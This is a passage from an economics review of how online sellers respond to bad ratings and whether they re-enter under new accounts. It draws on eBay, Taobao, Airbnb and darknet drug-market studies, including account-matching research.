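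He listed two pairs incorrectly, which left 198. In 84 of these both lots sold, in 40 only the old account's lot sold, in 27 only the new account's, and in 47 neither. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more to the old account, or $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. (An earlier draft, by Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, has 7.6 percent.)

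The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 percent less to 19 percent more. It also depends on how one treats lots with only one bidder, which sell at the starting price even if nobody else would have paid that much. If such a sale counts only as evidence that demand was no higher than the starting price, the premium rises to nearly 20 percent.

The 8.1 percent figure is a fairly direct measure of the newcomer penalty because Swanson, like a seller who starts over, lost his record but kept his stock and his skill at describing it. A real beginner would presumably do worse. Livingston's 2002 study of golf clubs on eBay, which Resnick and colleagues review, found a premium of more than 10 percent for sellers with over 675 positives compared with new ones, but some of that premium may reflect better listings.

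Calculating N, the total income a seller gives up, also requires knowing her costs, her sales and how long the penalty lasts. If buyers pay 8.1 percent more to the old account, a new one receives about 7.5 percent less. For a seller whose profit is normally a quarter of the price, that is 30 percent of her profit on each sale. The estimate uses unsold lots as evidence of what buyers would pay, but it leaves out the income a seller loses while her goods sit unsold, and the new accounts sold fewer lots than the old one (111 against 124). The gap did not narrow during the twelve weeks of the experiment, even though some new accounts had more than ten positive ratings by the end, so it is unclear when a new account would catch up.

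Some of the premium may come from loyal customers. People who had left Swanson feedback before the experiment made up 24 percent of the bidders on the old account's lots (counting a person once for each lot) and 11 percent on the new accounts' lots. The 8.1 percent may overstate what the ratings themselves are worth. But a seller who changes accounts also loses her regular customers unless she tells them where she has gone, so N should include this loss.

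Swanson opened his accounts for the experiment. The results can be used to estimate what starting over costs a seller, but not how many sellers would choose to do it. That number also depends on L, the income a seller loses by keeping a damaged account.

### Adding negative ratings

A second experiment bears on L, at least for young accounts. The researchers used invented names to buy lots from three of the new accounts and left each account one or two negative ratings, complaining that the item was in worse condition than described or did not match the listing. Swanson then listed 35 more pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair from an account with negatives and the other from an account without any.

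The negative feedback made no measurable difference. The accounts that had it sold 14 lots and the others sold 16. Buyers were willing to pay more to the account with negative feedback in 11 pairs and to the clean account in 9. With so few pairs, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect, and buyers may have discounted complaints from people who had no feedback of their own.

Resnick and colleagues think it more likely that most buyers never saw the complaints. At the time, eBay displayed only the net score beside a listing. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that a seller's percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003. Resnick offers another explanation in a University of Michigan press release, *Established eBay sellers get higher prices for good reputations* (2006). He says buyers are wary of new sellers whatever their feedback.

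Buyers who overlooked the complaints missed useful information. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings in early 1999, those who already had one neutral or negative rating received neutral or negative ratings on 2.5 percent of their later sales, compared with 0.7 percent for those who had none.

If one or two negative ratings don't harm a young account, its owner has no reason to replace it, even if a new one is free. In Wibral's experiment, by contrast, every buyer saw a seller's bad ratings before sending anything, and most sellers reset their ratings as soon as the bad ones outnumbered the good. Displaying complaints more prominently would therefore probably lead more sellers to want new accounts, unless the marketplace also made those accounts harder to get.

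## Account histories: who stops trading after bad feedback

The negative ratings in Swanson's experiment went to new accounts, which had little reputation to lose. To find out how a negative rating affects an established seller, Cabral and Hortaçsu reconstructed the histories of eBay accounts from their feedback pages. The accounts belonged to sellers of a few standard products, including IBM Thinkpad laptops, collectible coins and a 1998 Beanie Babies teddy bear. Cabral and Hortaçsu had no record of past sales, so they used the number of ratings each account received as a stand-in for the number of items it sold.

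### Sales after the first complaint

In the version of the study published in 2010, sellers' sales grew by 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and fell by 8 percent a week after it. If each rate lasted four weeks, a seller who started at 100 sales a week would reach 122 at the first rate and drop to 72 at the second. Later negative ratings had much less effect, as we would expect if buyers had already learned from the first one what kind of seller she was.

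Keeping a damaged account may therefore be expensive for sellers like these. However, the rating may not have caused the whole drop. A seller who takes on more orders than she can handle may ship late, receive a complaint and then deliberately slow down. Each sale is also another chance to get a complaint, so first negatives will tend to come during busy spells, after which sales would often have slowed anyway.

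Further negatives arrived 25 percent faster than the first. Sellers may have made less effort once they no longer had a spotless record, as Cabral and Hortaçsu's model predicts. Alternatively, buyers may have become more willing to complain after seeing an earlier complaint.

Ratings that buyers leave by mistake help separate these explanations, because they don't reflect anything the seller did. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) used eBay's internal data on 141,138 sellers who listed their first item in March 2011. eBay lets sellers ask buyers to withdraw a rating and records the reason, and some buyers confirmed that they had left a negative rating by accident. Hui and colleagues studied 187 sellers who had received such a rating, over the 30 days before and after it appeared.

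They first looked at purchases that buyers made before the mistaken rating but rated after it. These buyers were about one percentage point more likely to leave a negative rating, a large increase given that only 2.6 percent of all ratings were neutral or negative. The seller could hardly have caused this increase, because she had already made the sales, though she may not have shipped every item. For purchases made after the mistaken rating, the increase was almost exactly the same, but it should have been larger if sellers had also started to make less effort.

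The increase was about four percentage points for most sellers with short records, but less than one point for those with more than 73 positive ratings. An undeserved complaint can therefore lead to more complaints, mainly for young accounts.

This weakens the case that sellers stop trying after a first negative, but doesn't refute it. A seller who expects a mistaken rating to disappear still has a reputation to protect, so she has more reason to keep trying than one whose bad rating is permanent.

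Hui and colleagues also found that buyers were about four percentage points more likely to leave any rating after a mistaken negative rating. If the same was true in Cabral and Hortaçsu's sample, counting ratings slightly overstated sales after a first negative.

### Which eBay accounts stopped

Cabral and Hortaçsu also checked which of 819 sellers were still trading. Of these, 152 had made no transaction in the previous 45 days, and eBay no longer recognised the IDs of another 104. Together they make up 31 percent of the sample. The predicted probability of exit fell from 60 percent to about 20 percent as the number of positive ratings rose.

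The number of positive ratings, however, depends on an account's size and age as well as the quality of its service. Small, young businesses often close even when their customers are happy. *Reputation Premium and Reputation Management* (Fan, Ju and Xiao, 2016) compares new and established sellers on Taobao, China's biggest online marketplace, using a random quarter of all its sellers. Among established sellers, 79 percent were still trading a year later. Among sellers who had just started, only 34 percent were still trading after six months and 22 percent after a year.

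Dissatisfied buyers can't explain most of this gap, because the average share of positive ratings was about 99.5 percent in both groups. Taobao counts a rating as positive if the buyer leaves none, which raises both averages. Sellers with a lower share of positive ratings did leave more often. An established seller whose share was one percentage point lower was about 2 percentage points less likely to be trading a year later. For a new seller the difference was only 0.3 points, although one complaint can lower a new seller's share by several points.

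The Taobao figures also show that many accounts can close without many owners returning under new names. Taobao required every seller to register with a national identity card, which made a second account difficult to open, yet nearly four in five beginners left within a year. Most of them had presumably given up selling there or had only meant to try it.

For the same reason, the 31 percent exit rate on eBay doesn't measure how many sellers re-entered. It represents 256 accounts, and Cabral and Hortaçsu would have recorded the same number of exits whether 13 or 128 of the owners had come back under new names.

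The 104 unrecognised IDs are even harder to interpret. eBay may have closed some of these accounts, and their owners may have closed others. But a seller who had changed her pseudonym, as eBay allowed, would also count as an exit, even though she was still trading with her full feedback record. Including such sellers overstates how common exit was and mixes people who kept their reputation with people who may have been trying to escape it.

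More candid feedback doesn't necessarily drive sellers out either. Klein and colleagues found that after eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings in 2008, buyers became more satisfied but sellers did not leave more often.

### Complaints just before the end

The eBay accounts that stopped trading had received unusually many negative ratings shortly before. Negatives made up 4.38 percent of their last 25 ratings, compared with 1.61 percent of all their ratings. On average, an account had about 1.1 negatives in its last 25 ratings, compared with the 0.4 expected from its lifetime rate.

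These sellers may have cheated, or simply stopped answering messages and packing carefully, because they had already decided to leave. If so, their decision to leave caused the complaints, which buyers made after the sellers had abandoned their accounts.

The complaints could also have caused the decision to stop trading. A seller who always behaves the same way may get several complaints in one month by chance, lose sales, and give up. Her last ratings will then be worse than her average because she left after a bad run. Hui and colleagues' results make such runs more plausible, since one visible complaint makes the next buyers more critical.

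The averages fit both explanations. The excess is about 0.7 negatives per departing seller. That could mean that 7 percent of them each cheated ten buyers before disappearing while the rest drew no extra complaints, or that 70 percent each received one more complaint than usual. The first group would be committing fraud that ratings had failed to deter, while the second might include honest people driven out by bad luck as well as poor sellers whom the ratings had rightly exposed. Some sellers may fit neither explanation, such as someone who ships late and then closes her business because she has fallen ill or run out of money.

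To tell these cases apart, we would need to know whether the complaints were concentrated in a few accounts and whether buyers received anything at all. It would also help to know when each seller stopped buying stock. A seller who let her stock run down before the complaints arrived was probably planning to leave.

A seller's reason for leaving also affects what she is likely to do next. If she has cheated her last ten buyers, her old account is worth little, and a new one is her only way to keep selling on the same site. If she left because the business had stopped making money, a new account would help only if the complaints were the cause.

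### Markets where nobody checks names

Sellers on illegal drug markets have strong reasons to hide their identities, and the marketplaces don't require proof of identity. Users reach these websites through Tor, software that conceals their location, and pay in the digital currency Bitcoin. In other respects the sites resemble eBay, with pseudonyms, product pages and ratings. Silk Road, the first large one, ran from 2011 until the FBI closed it in October 2013. Many of these markets offer escrow, holding the buyer's money until the goods arrive, but sellers with good reputations have often been able to demand payment in advance.

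*The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) analysed more than 1.5 million rated drug sales from Silk Road and four of its successors. Between 1.2 and 2.9 percent of the ratings were negative, depending on the market. That is surprisingly few for a trade in which buyers cannot go to court, although many dissatisfied buyers may have said nothing.

They then followed 5,094 seller accounts on the four successor markets from month to month. When a seller's share of negative ratings was ten percentage points higher in one month, the seller's sales were about 20 percent lower in the next. This compares good and bad months for the same seller and adjusts for changes that affected everyone, so the result does not simply reflect poor sellers selling less.

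Sellers with worse ratings were also more likely to leave before the market itself closed. Across the four markets, where the average share of negatives was below 3%, each extra percentage point of negatives went with a probability of exit about 1.7 points higher. That figure ranged from 1.2 points on Nucleus to 6.5 on Silk Road 2.0. The sample includes only sellers who were active for at least three months in a row, so it leaves out anyone who opened an account, cheated a few buyers and left within weeks.

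Bhaskar and colleagues also sorted 32,574 negative ratings by the buyer's comment. About 60 percent concerned delivery, 29 percent scams, and only 7 percent the quality of the drugs. The comments don't always show whether a seller cheated or was unlucky, because a buyer whose parcel never arrives doesn't know whether customs seized it or the seller never sent it.

In online drug markets, accounts also disappear while trade continues. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then the largest market with nearly half of all online drug listings, shut it down and stole the money they were holding for users. Five weeks later the remaining markets had 43,622 listings, slightly more than all the markets, including Evolution, had before the closure. Many of Evolution's sellers had evidently moved, although a count of listings cannot show which ones or whether they kept their names. Most had good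 reason to keep a name that buyers knew, because they had lost their accounts through no fault of their own.

*Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* by Cuevas and Christin (2024) covers about 16,000 seller accounts on eight markets that operated between 2011 and 2023. They treated an account as having left after the last week in which it made a sale, unless it was still active in the market's final two weeks. They estimated how an account's average rating was related to its risk of leaving in any given week, comparing sellers in the same quarter of the revenue ranking and allowing for the type of goods they sold.

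On Silk Road the hazard ratio was 0.50 per rating point, so a seller with an average rating of five out of five was half as likely to leave in a given week as a similar seller with an average of four. If 4 percent of the lower-rated sellers left each week, 2 percent of the higher-rated ones would leave, and after half a year about 59 percent of the higher-rated sellers would remain, compared with 35 percent of the others. Higher-rated sellers were less likely to leave on every market, with hazard ratios from 0.36 to 0.69. Only the 0.69 result, from a market called Pandora, could easily be due to chance.

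A whole rating point is a big difference for an established account. Cuevas and Christin calculate that one leading seller, with 742 ratings and an average of 4.99, would need 254 one-star ratings to lose a point. An account with ten perfect ratings would need only four.

The average in this analysis includes every rating the account ever received. If some sellers cheated their final buyers, the resulting complaints lowered their averages, and those low averages then look like the reason they left. A stricter test is to predict who will leave using only what buyers could see at the time.

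Cuevas and Christin tried this too, with much less success. Their statistical models were poor at identifying which sellers would leave within the next one to three months, partly because few sellers leave in any period that short. They then ranked the active sellers each week and followed the fifth with the lowest average ratings. On most markets, these sellers lasted only slightly less time than a randomly chosen fifth. Rankings that also used sales and listings were better at identifying short-lived accounts.

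A bad average rating therefore gives buyers little warning that a particular seller is about to disappear. Escrow may be part of the reason, because if only well-rated sellers can demand payment in advance instead of using it, only they can run off with a large sum, and their ratings will look excellent until they do. Other sellers leave because they are arrested, lose a supplier or retire, and their ratings need not fall beforehand.

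Sellers whose pseudonym also appeared on another market tended to stay longer. On five of the eight markets, they were 32 to 41 percent less likely than other sellers to leave in a given week. Many people who could have taken a new name for each market evidently preferred to keep one, presumably because they valued their reputation more than a clean start. However, matching pseudonyms finds only the sellers who kept them. A seller who dropped a name with a bad reputation on one market and joined the next under a new name would appear to be two people.

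In *Entrepreneurs on the Darknet*, Batikas and Kretschmer found that inexperienced drug sellers tended to leave after negative feedback, while experienced ones added listings. Some of the beginners may have started again under new names, since they had little reputation to give up. But beginners would also leave if they decided they were bad at the business, and then few would come back.

### Responses short of exit

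Sellers can stay and recover by adding listings, which bring in more customers whose good ratings dilute the bad ones. They can also change what they promise. *Bad reviews push Airbnb hosts to rethink their positioning, study finds* (Stafford, 2025) describes research by Karl Taeuscher and others on more than 80,000 Airbnb hosts in large American cities. Hosts who received negative reviews were much more likely to change the category of their property, for example from "loft" to "apartment".

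The hosts usually chose a neighbouring category, often one that covers a wider range of homes. The effect was strongest for labels like "villa" and "loft", which mean different things to different guests, and weaker for "houseboat" or "tent". The researchers conclude that hosts rarely reconsider their category until something goes wrong. A guest who expected a loft and found an ordinary flat may have had no other complaint, so a more accurate label can prevent the next complaint. Changing the label also keeps the old reviews visible, while taking the page down and listing the home again hides them.

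New sellers on Taobao cut their prices, though not in response to bad feedback. Taobao adds up a seller's ratings and converts the total into a grade, which it displays as hearts, diamonds or crowns. Fan and colleagues found that when new sellers moved up a grade, their average price per item fell by about 3 percent and the number of items they sold rose by about 5 percent. These sellers appear to have given up income to reach the higher grades sooner. When established sellers moved up a grade, they sold more at higher prices, and their monthly revenue rose by 38 percent.

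Fan and colleagues also report that each step up lowered a new seller's monthly revenue by 17 percent. This is hard to reconcile with a 3 percent fall in price and a 5 percent rise in sales. The revenue calculation uses percentage changes and counts a month without sales as one Chinese cent of revenue, so those months may have a large effect on the result. The price and sales figures are probably more reliable.

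The Taobao results suggest that on a site where sellers, rather than bidders, set the prices, the newcomer penalty can consist of the lower prices sellers choose to charge while they build a record. A seller who replaced a damaged account would have to go through this stage again and would also lose the extra revenue that came with her old grade.

### How soon buyers find out about a new account

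How much a low-quality seller gains from a new account depends on how long buyers take to recognise her low quality again. Hui and colleagues estimated this with a model in which every seller is either high or low quality. They asked 1,000 American online shoppers what they expected from eBay sellers. On average, the shoppers thought 69 percent of new sellers were high quality. They expected a good experience 88 percent of the time with a high-quality seller and 49 percent of the time with a low-quality one.

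These answers imply that early ratings should matter a lot. If a new seller's first buyer leaves a positive rating, the next buyer should raise his estimate that she is a high-quality seller from 69 to 80 percent. If the first rating is negative, he should lower it to 34 percent, and it would take three positive ratings in a row to bring the estimate back to where it started.

But buyers don't rate every sale, and they are much less likely to report a bad experience than a good one. Hui and colleagues chose the remaining parts of their model to match patterns in eBay's data. In that model, a new seller's first buyer leaves a rating about 77 percent of the time after a good experience but only 19 percent after a bad one. A buyer who understands this will treat a missing rating as a mild warning.

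They then simulated 10,000 sellers. Before any sales, a buyer's best guess was that every seller was of high quality, which was right 69 percent of the time. After 25 sales, which produced 17 ratings on average, a buyer could classify sellers correctly 95 percent of the time. If buyers had been as willing to report bad experiences as good ones, they would have learned almost as fast as if everyone had left a rating.

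The estimate depends heavily on the model. *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?*, an earlier version of the study, concluded that it takes about 100 sales, or 65 to 70 ratings, to reveal a seller's type. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) keep the figure of 25. The 2023 result comes from a model that assumes buyers can see which sales received no rating and know exactly how raters behave. Real buyers who glance at a percentage will learn more slowly. On the other hand, the shoppers were asked to think of low-quality sellers as not-so-good ones rather than as frauds. A seller who ships nothing would give every buyer a bad experience, so she should be easier to recognise, provided that her buyers leave feedback.

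A seller can take anywhere from a month to many years to make 25 sales. The busiest 5 percent of eBay's new sellers averaged 324 sales each in their first year, so they reached 25 in about four weeks. Buyers took about two weeks to leave a rating, so a poor seller with that many sales might be recognised after about six weeks. To escape her ratings, she would need to open a new account several times a year, paying the account cost and the newcomer penalty each time.

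The other 95 percent made about eight sales each in their first year. At that pace, an account would need about three years to reach 25 sales, and most new accounts probably never do. For as long as a small seller uses a new account, buyers may have little chance of telling whether the seller is a returning cheat or an honest beginner.

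## Sellers followed from one account to the next

A buyer has little information about a new account, but a researcher with records of a whole market can sometimes work out who owns it, if something about the seller stays the same across accounts. A host who takes down a badly rated flat and lists it again still has the same flat in the same street. A drug seller may keep using the same encryption key or photographing his goods on the same black table.

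### Airbnb homes in Portland

The most direct measurement of re-entry comes from Portland, Oregon. Researchers followed 2,405 Airbnb listings that hosts first advertised in 2016, using records from InsideAirbnb, a website that regularly copies Airbnb's public pages and has Portland data going back to March 2015. They counted a listing as inactive if it disappeared for a year. Because many hosts who give up never delete their pages, the researchers also counted a listing as inactive if, for eleven months, the host didn't update the calendar and no guest left a review.

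By 2019, only 725 of the listings (30 percent) were still active. Airbnb at that time rounded a listing's average rating to the nearest half star, so an average of about 4.75 was enough to display five stars. In Portland, 72 percent of listings displayed five. Allowing for price and type of home, a typical listing from 2016 had a 41 percent chance of still being active in 2019 if it displayed five stars, and a 23 percent chance if it displayed four and a half. The chance was close to zero if it displayed three and a half or fewer.

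These figures use each listing's last rating, which may be low because the host had already lost interest. But earlier ratings also predicted survival. Listings with five stars in March 2017 were about 42 percentage points more likely to last until 2019 than those with three and a half or fewer.

Even so, bad ratings cannot explain most of the departures. Of the 1,680 listings that went inactive, only 385 had a rating below five stars. The rest had the top rating or none, so their hosts had no bad score to escape.

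The researchers then checked whether any of those 385 homes came back, using four rules:

- The new listing had to be within 252 metres of the old one. Airbnb blurs the locations it shows, and when a listing's displayed position changed, it nearly always moved by less than this.
- It had to appear no more than two weeks before the old listing went inactive and no more than a month after.
- The main features had to be identical, including the number of bedrooms and the number and type of beds.
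- The main photograph and the description had to be compatible. The researchers compared these by eye.

They searched first among the same host's other listings, and then among hosts who had registered with Airbnb at about the time the old listing became inactive. They found 13 returns out of 385 (3.4 percent), seven under the same host account and six under a new one.

Some of the thirteen apparent returns may have other explanations. Three of the seven returns under an existing account probably involve a single home. Several flats in a block can have the same layout, and a home that reappears under a new account may have a new owner or managing agent.

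The researchers still call their figure a lower bound, because they probably missed more returns than they wrongly included. Hosts may have relisted some homes outside the six-week window, and two sets of photographs of the same home do not always show the same rooms. The researchers also left out hosts with five stars who relisted to get rid of a hostile written review.

### Allowing for missed returns

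If we knew how reliable the matching was, we could correct for wrong matches and missed returns. The actual number of returns is the number of matches times the share that are right, divided by the share of returns the researchers found. If all thirteen matches are right but the researchers found only one return in four, 52 homes came back, or about 14 percent of the 385. The table also shows the result if only ten of the matches are right.

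| Share of returns found | Re-entry rate if all 13 matches are right | Re-entry rate if 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| One in two | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| One in four | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| One in ten | 33.8% | 26.0% |

The one-in-four figure is only an illustration, since nobody has tested these rules on homes whose hosts are known to have returned. Airbnb could run that test because it knows the exact addresses. The estimate also rests on only thirteen cases, so chance alone makes anything from about 2 to 6 percent plausible before the correction, and 8 to 23 percent after multiplying by four.

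Re-entry would be the usual response only if the researchers had missed a very large share of the returns. For half of the 385 hosts to have come back, the researchers would have to have missed fourteen of every fifteen returns.

But the 385 include many hosts who had little to gain by starting again. Listings without a rating went inactive about as often as those with between three and a half and four stars, so a host with four and a half stars would probably have been worse off relisting. The comparison is imperfect, because some unrated listings belonged to people who were never serious about hosting. If, for example, 100 of the 385 had four stars or fewer and all thirteen returns came from this group, the re-entry rate among hosts with a real reason to relist would be 13 percent even if the researchers missed no returns, and 52 percent if they found only one in four.

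### What a fixed address changes

The rules would be much less useful on eBay. In Portland, the researchers only had to compare a home with others within 252 metres, but an eBay seller of old postcards could be the same person as any of thousands of others with similar stock. A search for returning eBay sellers would probably miss a larger share of them, so a low count would be weaker evidence that few had returned.

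A fixed address also makes starting over less tempting. Airbnb can recognise a relisted home at least as well as a researcher can. Many faults also stay with the home. If guests complained about a noisy street, later guests will too, so a new page will not keep a clean record for long.

On the other hand, a host can relist without opening a new account, so the account cost may be close to zero. The newcomer penalty also seems moderate. Carnehl, Schaefer and colleagues (2022) find that new Airbnb hosts typically start 7 percent below their later prices, close to the 8 percent difference between old and new accounts in the eBay postcard experiment. Part of this discount is an investment, because guests give better ratings when they pay less. Carnehl and colleagues estimate that the discount raises a host's later monthly revenue by 3 percent.

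Hosts who are willing to lie can also give a false address. In April 2026, two cousins who had rented out homes across the United States pleaded guilty to federal crimes. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two Cousins Plead Guilty to Federal Crimes*, they took down listings with bad reviews and relisted the same properties under new identifiers. One platform banned them in 2015 after repeated cancellations and complaints, but they kept listing properties through accounts in other names. Some of their listings gave false addresses, so the Portland rules would have missed those listings.

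*2 Indicted in $8.5 Million Nationwide Airbnb/Vrbo Scam*, the Justice Department's announcement of an earlier indictment in the case, alleges fraud involving more than 10,000 reservations at nearly 100 properties. A small percentage of hosts can therefore affect a much larger percentage of guests, which the Portland rate doesn't show because it is based only on listings.

Hosts also relist for reasons unrelated to ratings. New York State forbids most rentals of whole apartments for less than 30 days. Jia and Wagman (2018), in *Platform, Anonymity, and Illegal Actors*, studied Manhattan after the city announced $10 million for enforcement in November 2015, and again after the state banned advertisements for such rentals in October 2016. Both times, prices for entire homes rose and vacancies fell, as one would expect if some hosts had withdrawn. Private rooms, which hosts may generally rent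 out if they live there, became about 6 percent cheaper and stood empty more often.

Jia and Wagman conclude that some hosts withdrew whole apartments and offered them again as private rooms. They did not match individual listings, so they cannot count how many hosts did this. But their result means a researcher who finds the same home on a new page still needs to find out why the host moved it.

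### Evolution's sellers start again on Agora

Unlike the Portland hosts, who could choose whether to relist, drug sellers on Evolution had to leave when its operators shut it down in March 2015. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2022) followed those who moved to Agora, the only large market left, and measured what they lost by starting again without a rating.

The researchers traced the sellers by their encryption keys. Buyers on these markets have to send the seller a postal address, which they encrypt with a public key, a long string of characters that the seller posts on their page. Only someone with the matching private key can read the address, so accounts on two markets that display the same public key usually belong to the same seller.

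Before Evolution closed, the sellers who later moved to Agora had stable, very high ratings. Their ratings on Agora started much lower and took about three months to recover, roughly as long as any new seller needed to become established.

Eschenbaum and Liebert compared the price each seller charged for a particular quantity of a drug before and after the closure. They accounted for changes in the whole market by using the prices of sellers who had not moved. The movers' prices fell gradually, were about 9 percent lower after seven to nine weeks, and returned to normal after 12 or 13.

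If buyers simply demanded a discount from unknown sellers, prices should have been lowest when the movers arrived, since their ratings were worst then, but prices were lowest two months later. Perhaps the sellers began by asking their old prices and lowered them when they saw how buyers responded. These are advertised prices, so they don't show what buyers would have paid in the first weeks.

The average seller lost an estimated $4,800 in revenue over the twelve weeks. Cocaine sellers lost about $7,000, cannabis sellers $1,500 and amphetamine sellers $1,170. These amounts are rough because Agora showed each seller's number of sales only as a range, such as 100 to 150, so Eschenbaum and Liebert had to estimate the exact number. If they count only sales that buyers reviewed, about 210 per seller, the average loss is $2,900. That is probably too low, since not every buyer leaves a review. An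 average order was worth about $255, so $2,900 is roughly 5 percent of the revenue from those 210 orders.

Both totals count only the effect of lower prices. Eschenbaum and Liebert find no change in how fast the movers made sales, but other figures in the study make this doubtful. These sellers received about 40 new reviews in an average week before the closure and fewer than 18 afterwards. Agora was often unreachable that spring, which may explain some of the drop. Buyers may also have been slower to order from accounts without a record. If so, the sellers could easily have lost more from missing orders than from lower prices.

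If we ignore missing orders, the newcomer penalty was less than one week's revenue. Suppose complaints have cut a seller's orders by a fifth, and half of her revenue is profit. After six or seven weeks, keeping the damaged account would have cost her as much as the whole newcomer period on a new one. Switching would therefore soon pay for itself if the new account recovered as quickly as the movers' accounts did.

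### Sellers who wanted their customers to recognise them

It probably would not recover as quickly, because the movers were unusually good sellers. Shortly before the closure, the movers who sold cannabis had an average rating of 99.7 out of 100, compared with 97.6 for Evolution's other cannabis sellers. The gap was about as large for cocaine but very small for amphetamine. Two points is a lot on a market where most ratings are perfect, and most of the movers ranked in the top quarter.

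Such sellers had good reason to keep their keys, because a returning customer could check the key and know that he was dealing with the same person. According to the Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*, Archetyp, a later drug market, encouraged sellers to post messages signed with their old keys, which linked their new accounts to their profiles on earlier markets.

A seller who wants to hide a bad record has to give up her old key, and with it any customers who were still loyal to her. The sellers who moved also recovered because they gave good service and earned good ratings again. A seller who continues to disappoint her buyers will collect complaints on the new account too, and may never be able to charge as much as an established seller.

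Buyers on Agora also had less reason than usual to distrust newcomers that spring, because many of the new accounts belonged to reputable sellers from Evolution. But they had just seen a market's operators steal their money, which may have made them more cautious about everyone. On balance, a 9 percent price cut that disappears within three months is probably close to the least that a seller with something to hide could expect.

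Only about one in ten of the sellers who had traded solely on Evolution appeared on Agora under their old keys. The others may have stopped selling, moved to smaller markets, or joined Agora with a new name and key. Total listings recovered quickly after Evolution closed, which suggests that more sellers moved than can be traced by their keys, but existing sellers adding listings would have had the same effect.

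The untraced sellers had lower ratings than the traced ones. We would expect this if sellers with poor records stopped using their old keys and returned under new identities, but also if they went out of business.

### Sellers with a reason to drop their names

In July 2017, many sellers gained a strong reason, unrelated to ratings, to change their identities. The FBI shut down AlphaBay, then the largest drug market, and many of its users moved to a smaller one called Hansa. The Dutch police had secretly been running Hansa for weeks and reading its users' messages. They closed it on 20 July and announced what they had done.

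van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at all 220 sellers who registered that July and August on the forum of Dream Market, the next place of refuge. They searched for each one on Grams, a search engine that linked sellers' accounts by name and key, and found earlier accounts for 131. Two-thirds of these had kept both their name and their key. Another 20 percent had changed only the key, 8 percent only the name, and 6 percent both, though not thoroughly enough to prevent a match.

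Grams found no history for the remaining 89 sellers. After the police revealed their operation, the number of such sellers kept rising, while the number arriving from Hansa levelled off. Van Wegberg and Verburgh take this as a sign that many experienced sellers had abandoned their reputations and started over.

They may well be right, but some of the 89 were surely beginners, and the data do not distinguish the two groups. It would help to know how many sellers without a history joined Dream Market in an ordinary month. If it was 30, normal arrivals would account for most of the 89. If it was five, nearly 80 of them would be in excess of the normal number.

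Most of the traced sellers kept the names their customers recognised, even though they had reason to fear that the police knew who they were. If the risk of prison did not make these sellers give up a good reputation, one or two complaints probably would not either.

### How many sellers have several accounts

Linked accounts are common on drug markets. Eschenbaum and Liebert found that 3,005 accounts on Evolution and Agora belonged to 2,344 sellers. About a quarter of the sellers had more than one account, and nearly all of those sellers had one on each market.

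Tai, Soska and Christin (2019), in *Adversarial Matching of Dark Net Market Vendor Accounts*, used more than shared keys to match accounts from a dozen markets between 2011 and 2018. They trained a program on pairs of accounts known to share a key. For each pair, the program compared names, descriptions, goods, prices and sale dates, and estimated how likely it was that both accounts had the same owner. The method attributed 22,163 accounts to 15,652 sellers, of whom 12,155 had one account, 1,909 had two, and two had eleven each.

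Researchers have reason to look beyond keys because anyone can copy a public key and post it as their own. Tai and colleagues describe a seller of counterfeit goods from Hong Kong who displayed the key of a well-known seller of Indian medicines and claimed on forums to be the same business. In 2017, the Dutch police took over at least a dozen accounts on Dream Market and put their own key on every page. A researcher who matched accounts only by key would have concluded that one person owned them all.

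Wang, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *You Are Your Photographs*, used photographs instead. Drug sellers often photograph their own goods to prove they have them, and they tend to repeat the same backgrounds, angles and arrangements. Wang and colleagues trained image-recognition software to identify sellers by these habits and applied it to 2,528 accounts on Agora, Evolution and Silk Road 2 that had more than 20 photographs each. They checked the suggested matches by hand, using names, descriptions and buyers' comments. They confirmed 715 pairs of accounts on different markets, but only 23 pairs on the same market, where they found another 22 probable pairs.

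The 715 pairs are not evidence that sellers were trying to escape bad ratings. In most of the suggested matches across markets, the two accounts had the same username, and some sellers openly advertised their other accounts. Selling on several markets lets a seller reach more customers and keep trading if one market disappears. Some of the accounts that Tai and colleagues matched were hardly used, and their owners may have opened them only to stop anyone else from taking the name.

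Pairs on the same market are more suspicious. A second account usually broke the market's rules and required another deposit of several hundred dollars before the seller could list anything. Wang and colleagues found posts by buyers that connected at least three of their pairs to scams. On Evolution and Silk Road 2, the smaller account in a pair also tended to charge much less than the larger one for the same type of product. Wang and colleagues suggest that the seller may have been luring buyers into a fraud, but new accounts often have to charge less, so low prices would be normal for an honest second account too.

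A seller can run two accounts at once, cheating buyers through the small one and keeping the rating of the large one clean. To show that a fraudulent seller instead re-entered to escape bad feedback, a researcher would need to find that the first account received complaints and stopped trading, and that the second opened at about that time without a record. Neither Tai and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how often this happened.

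The 23 confirmed pairs involve fewer than 2 percent of the accounts that Wang and colleagues examined. The true share of double accounts may be higher, because the study included only accounts with more than 20 photographs. Someone who opened an account to cheat a few buyers and leave would rarely have posted that many.

Matching also works best on sellers who are not trying to hide. With the settings that Tai and colleagues used for their main count, the program found about 80 percent of the pairs that shared a key. They then tried it on seven criminal cases in which prosecutors had tied several accounts to one person and which involved accounts in their data. With the same settings, the program found none of the links. With a looser setting it found one, and with a very loose setting, suitable only for suggesting leads to an investigator, it found links in three more cases.

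Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, and drug sellers who risk prison presumably hide more carefully than Airbnb hosts with four-star ratings. Still, the contrast between 80 percent and none out of seven makes it plausible that the Portland researchers missed most of the hosts who wanted to return unnoticed.

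## When eBay made bad feedback easier to give

Sellers who attract complaints differ in many ways from sellers who don't, so we can't tell from account histories alone whether complaints make sellers leave. A rule change on eBay in May 2008 allows a better test, because it made buyers across the site more willing to complain for reasons unrelated to any one seller's conduct. If bad feedback drives sellers out, or into new accounts, more accounts should have stopped trading soon afterwards.

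### Why buyers had kept quiet

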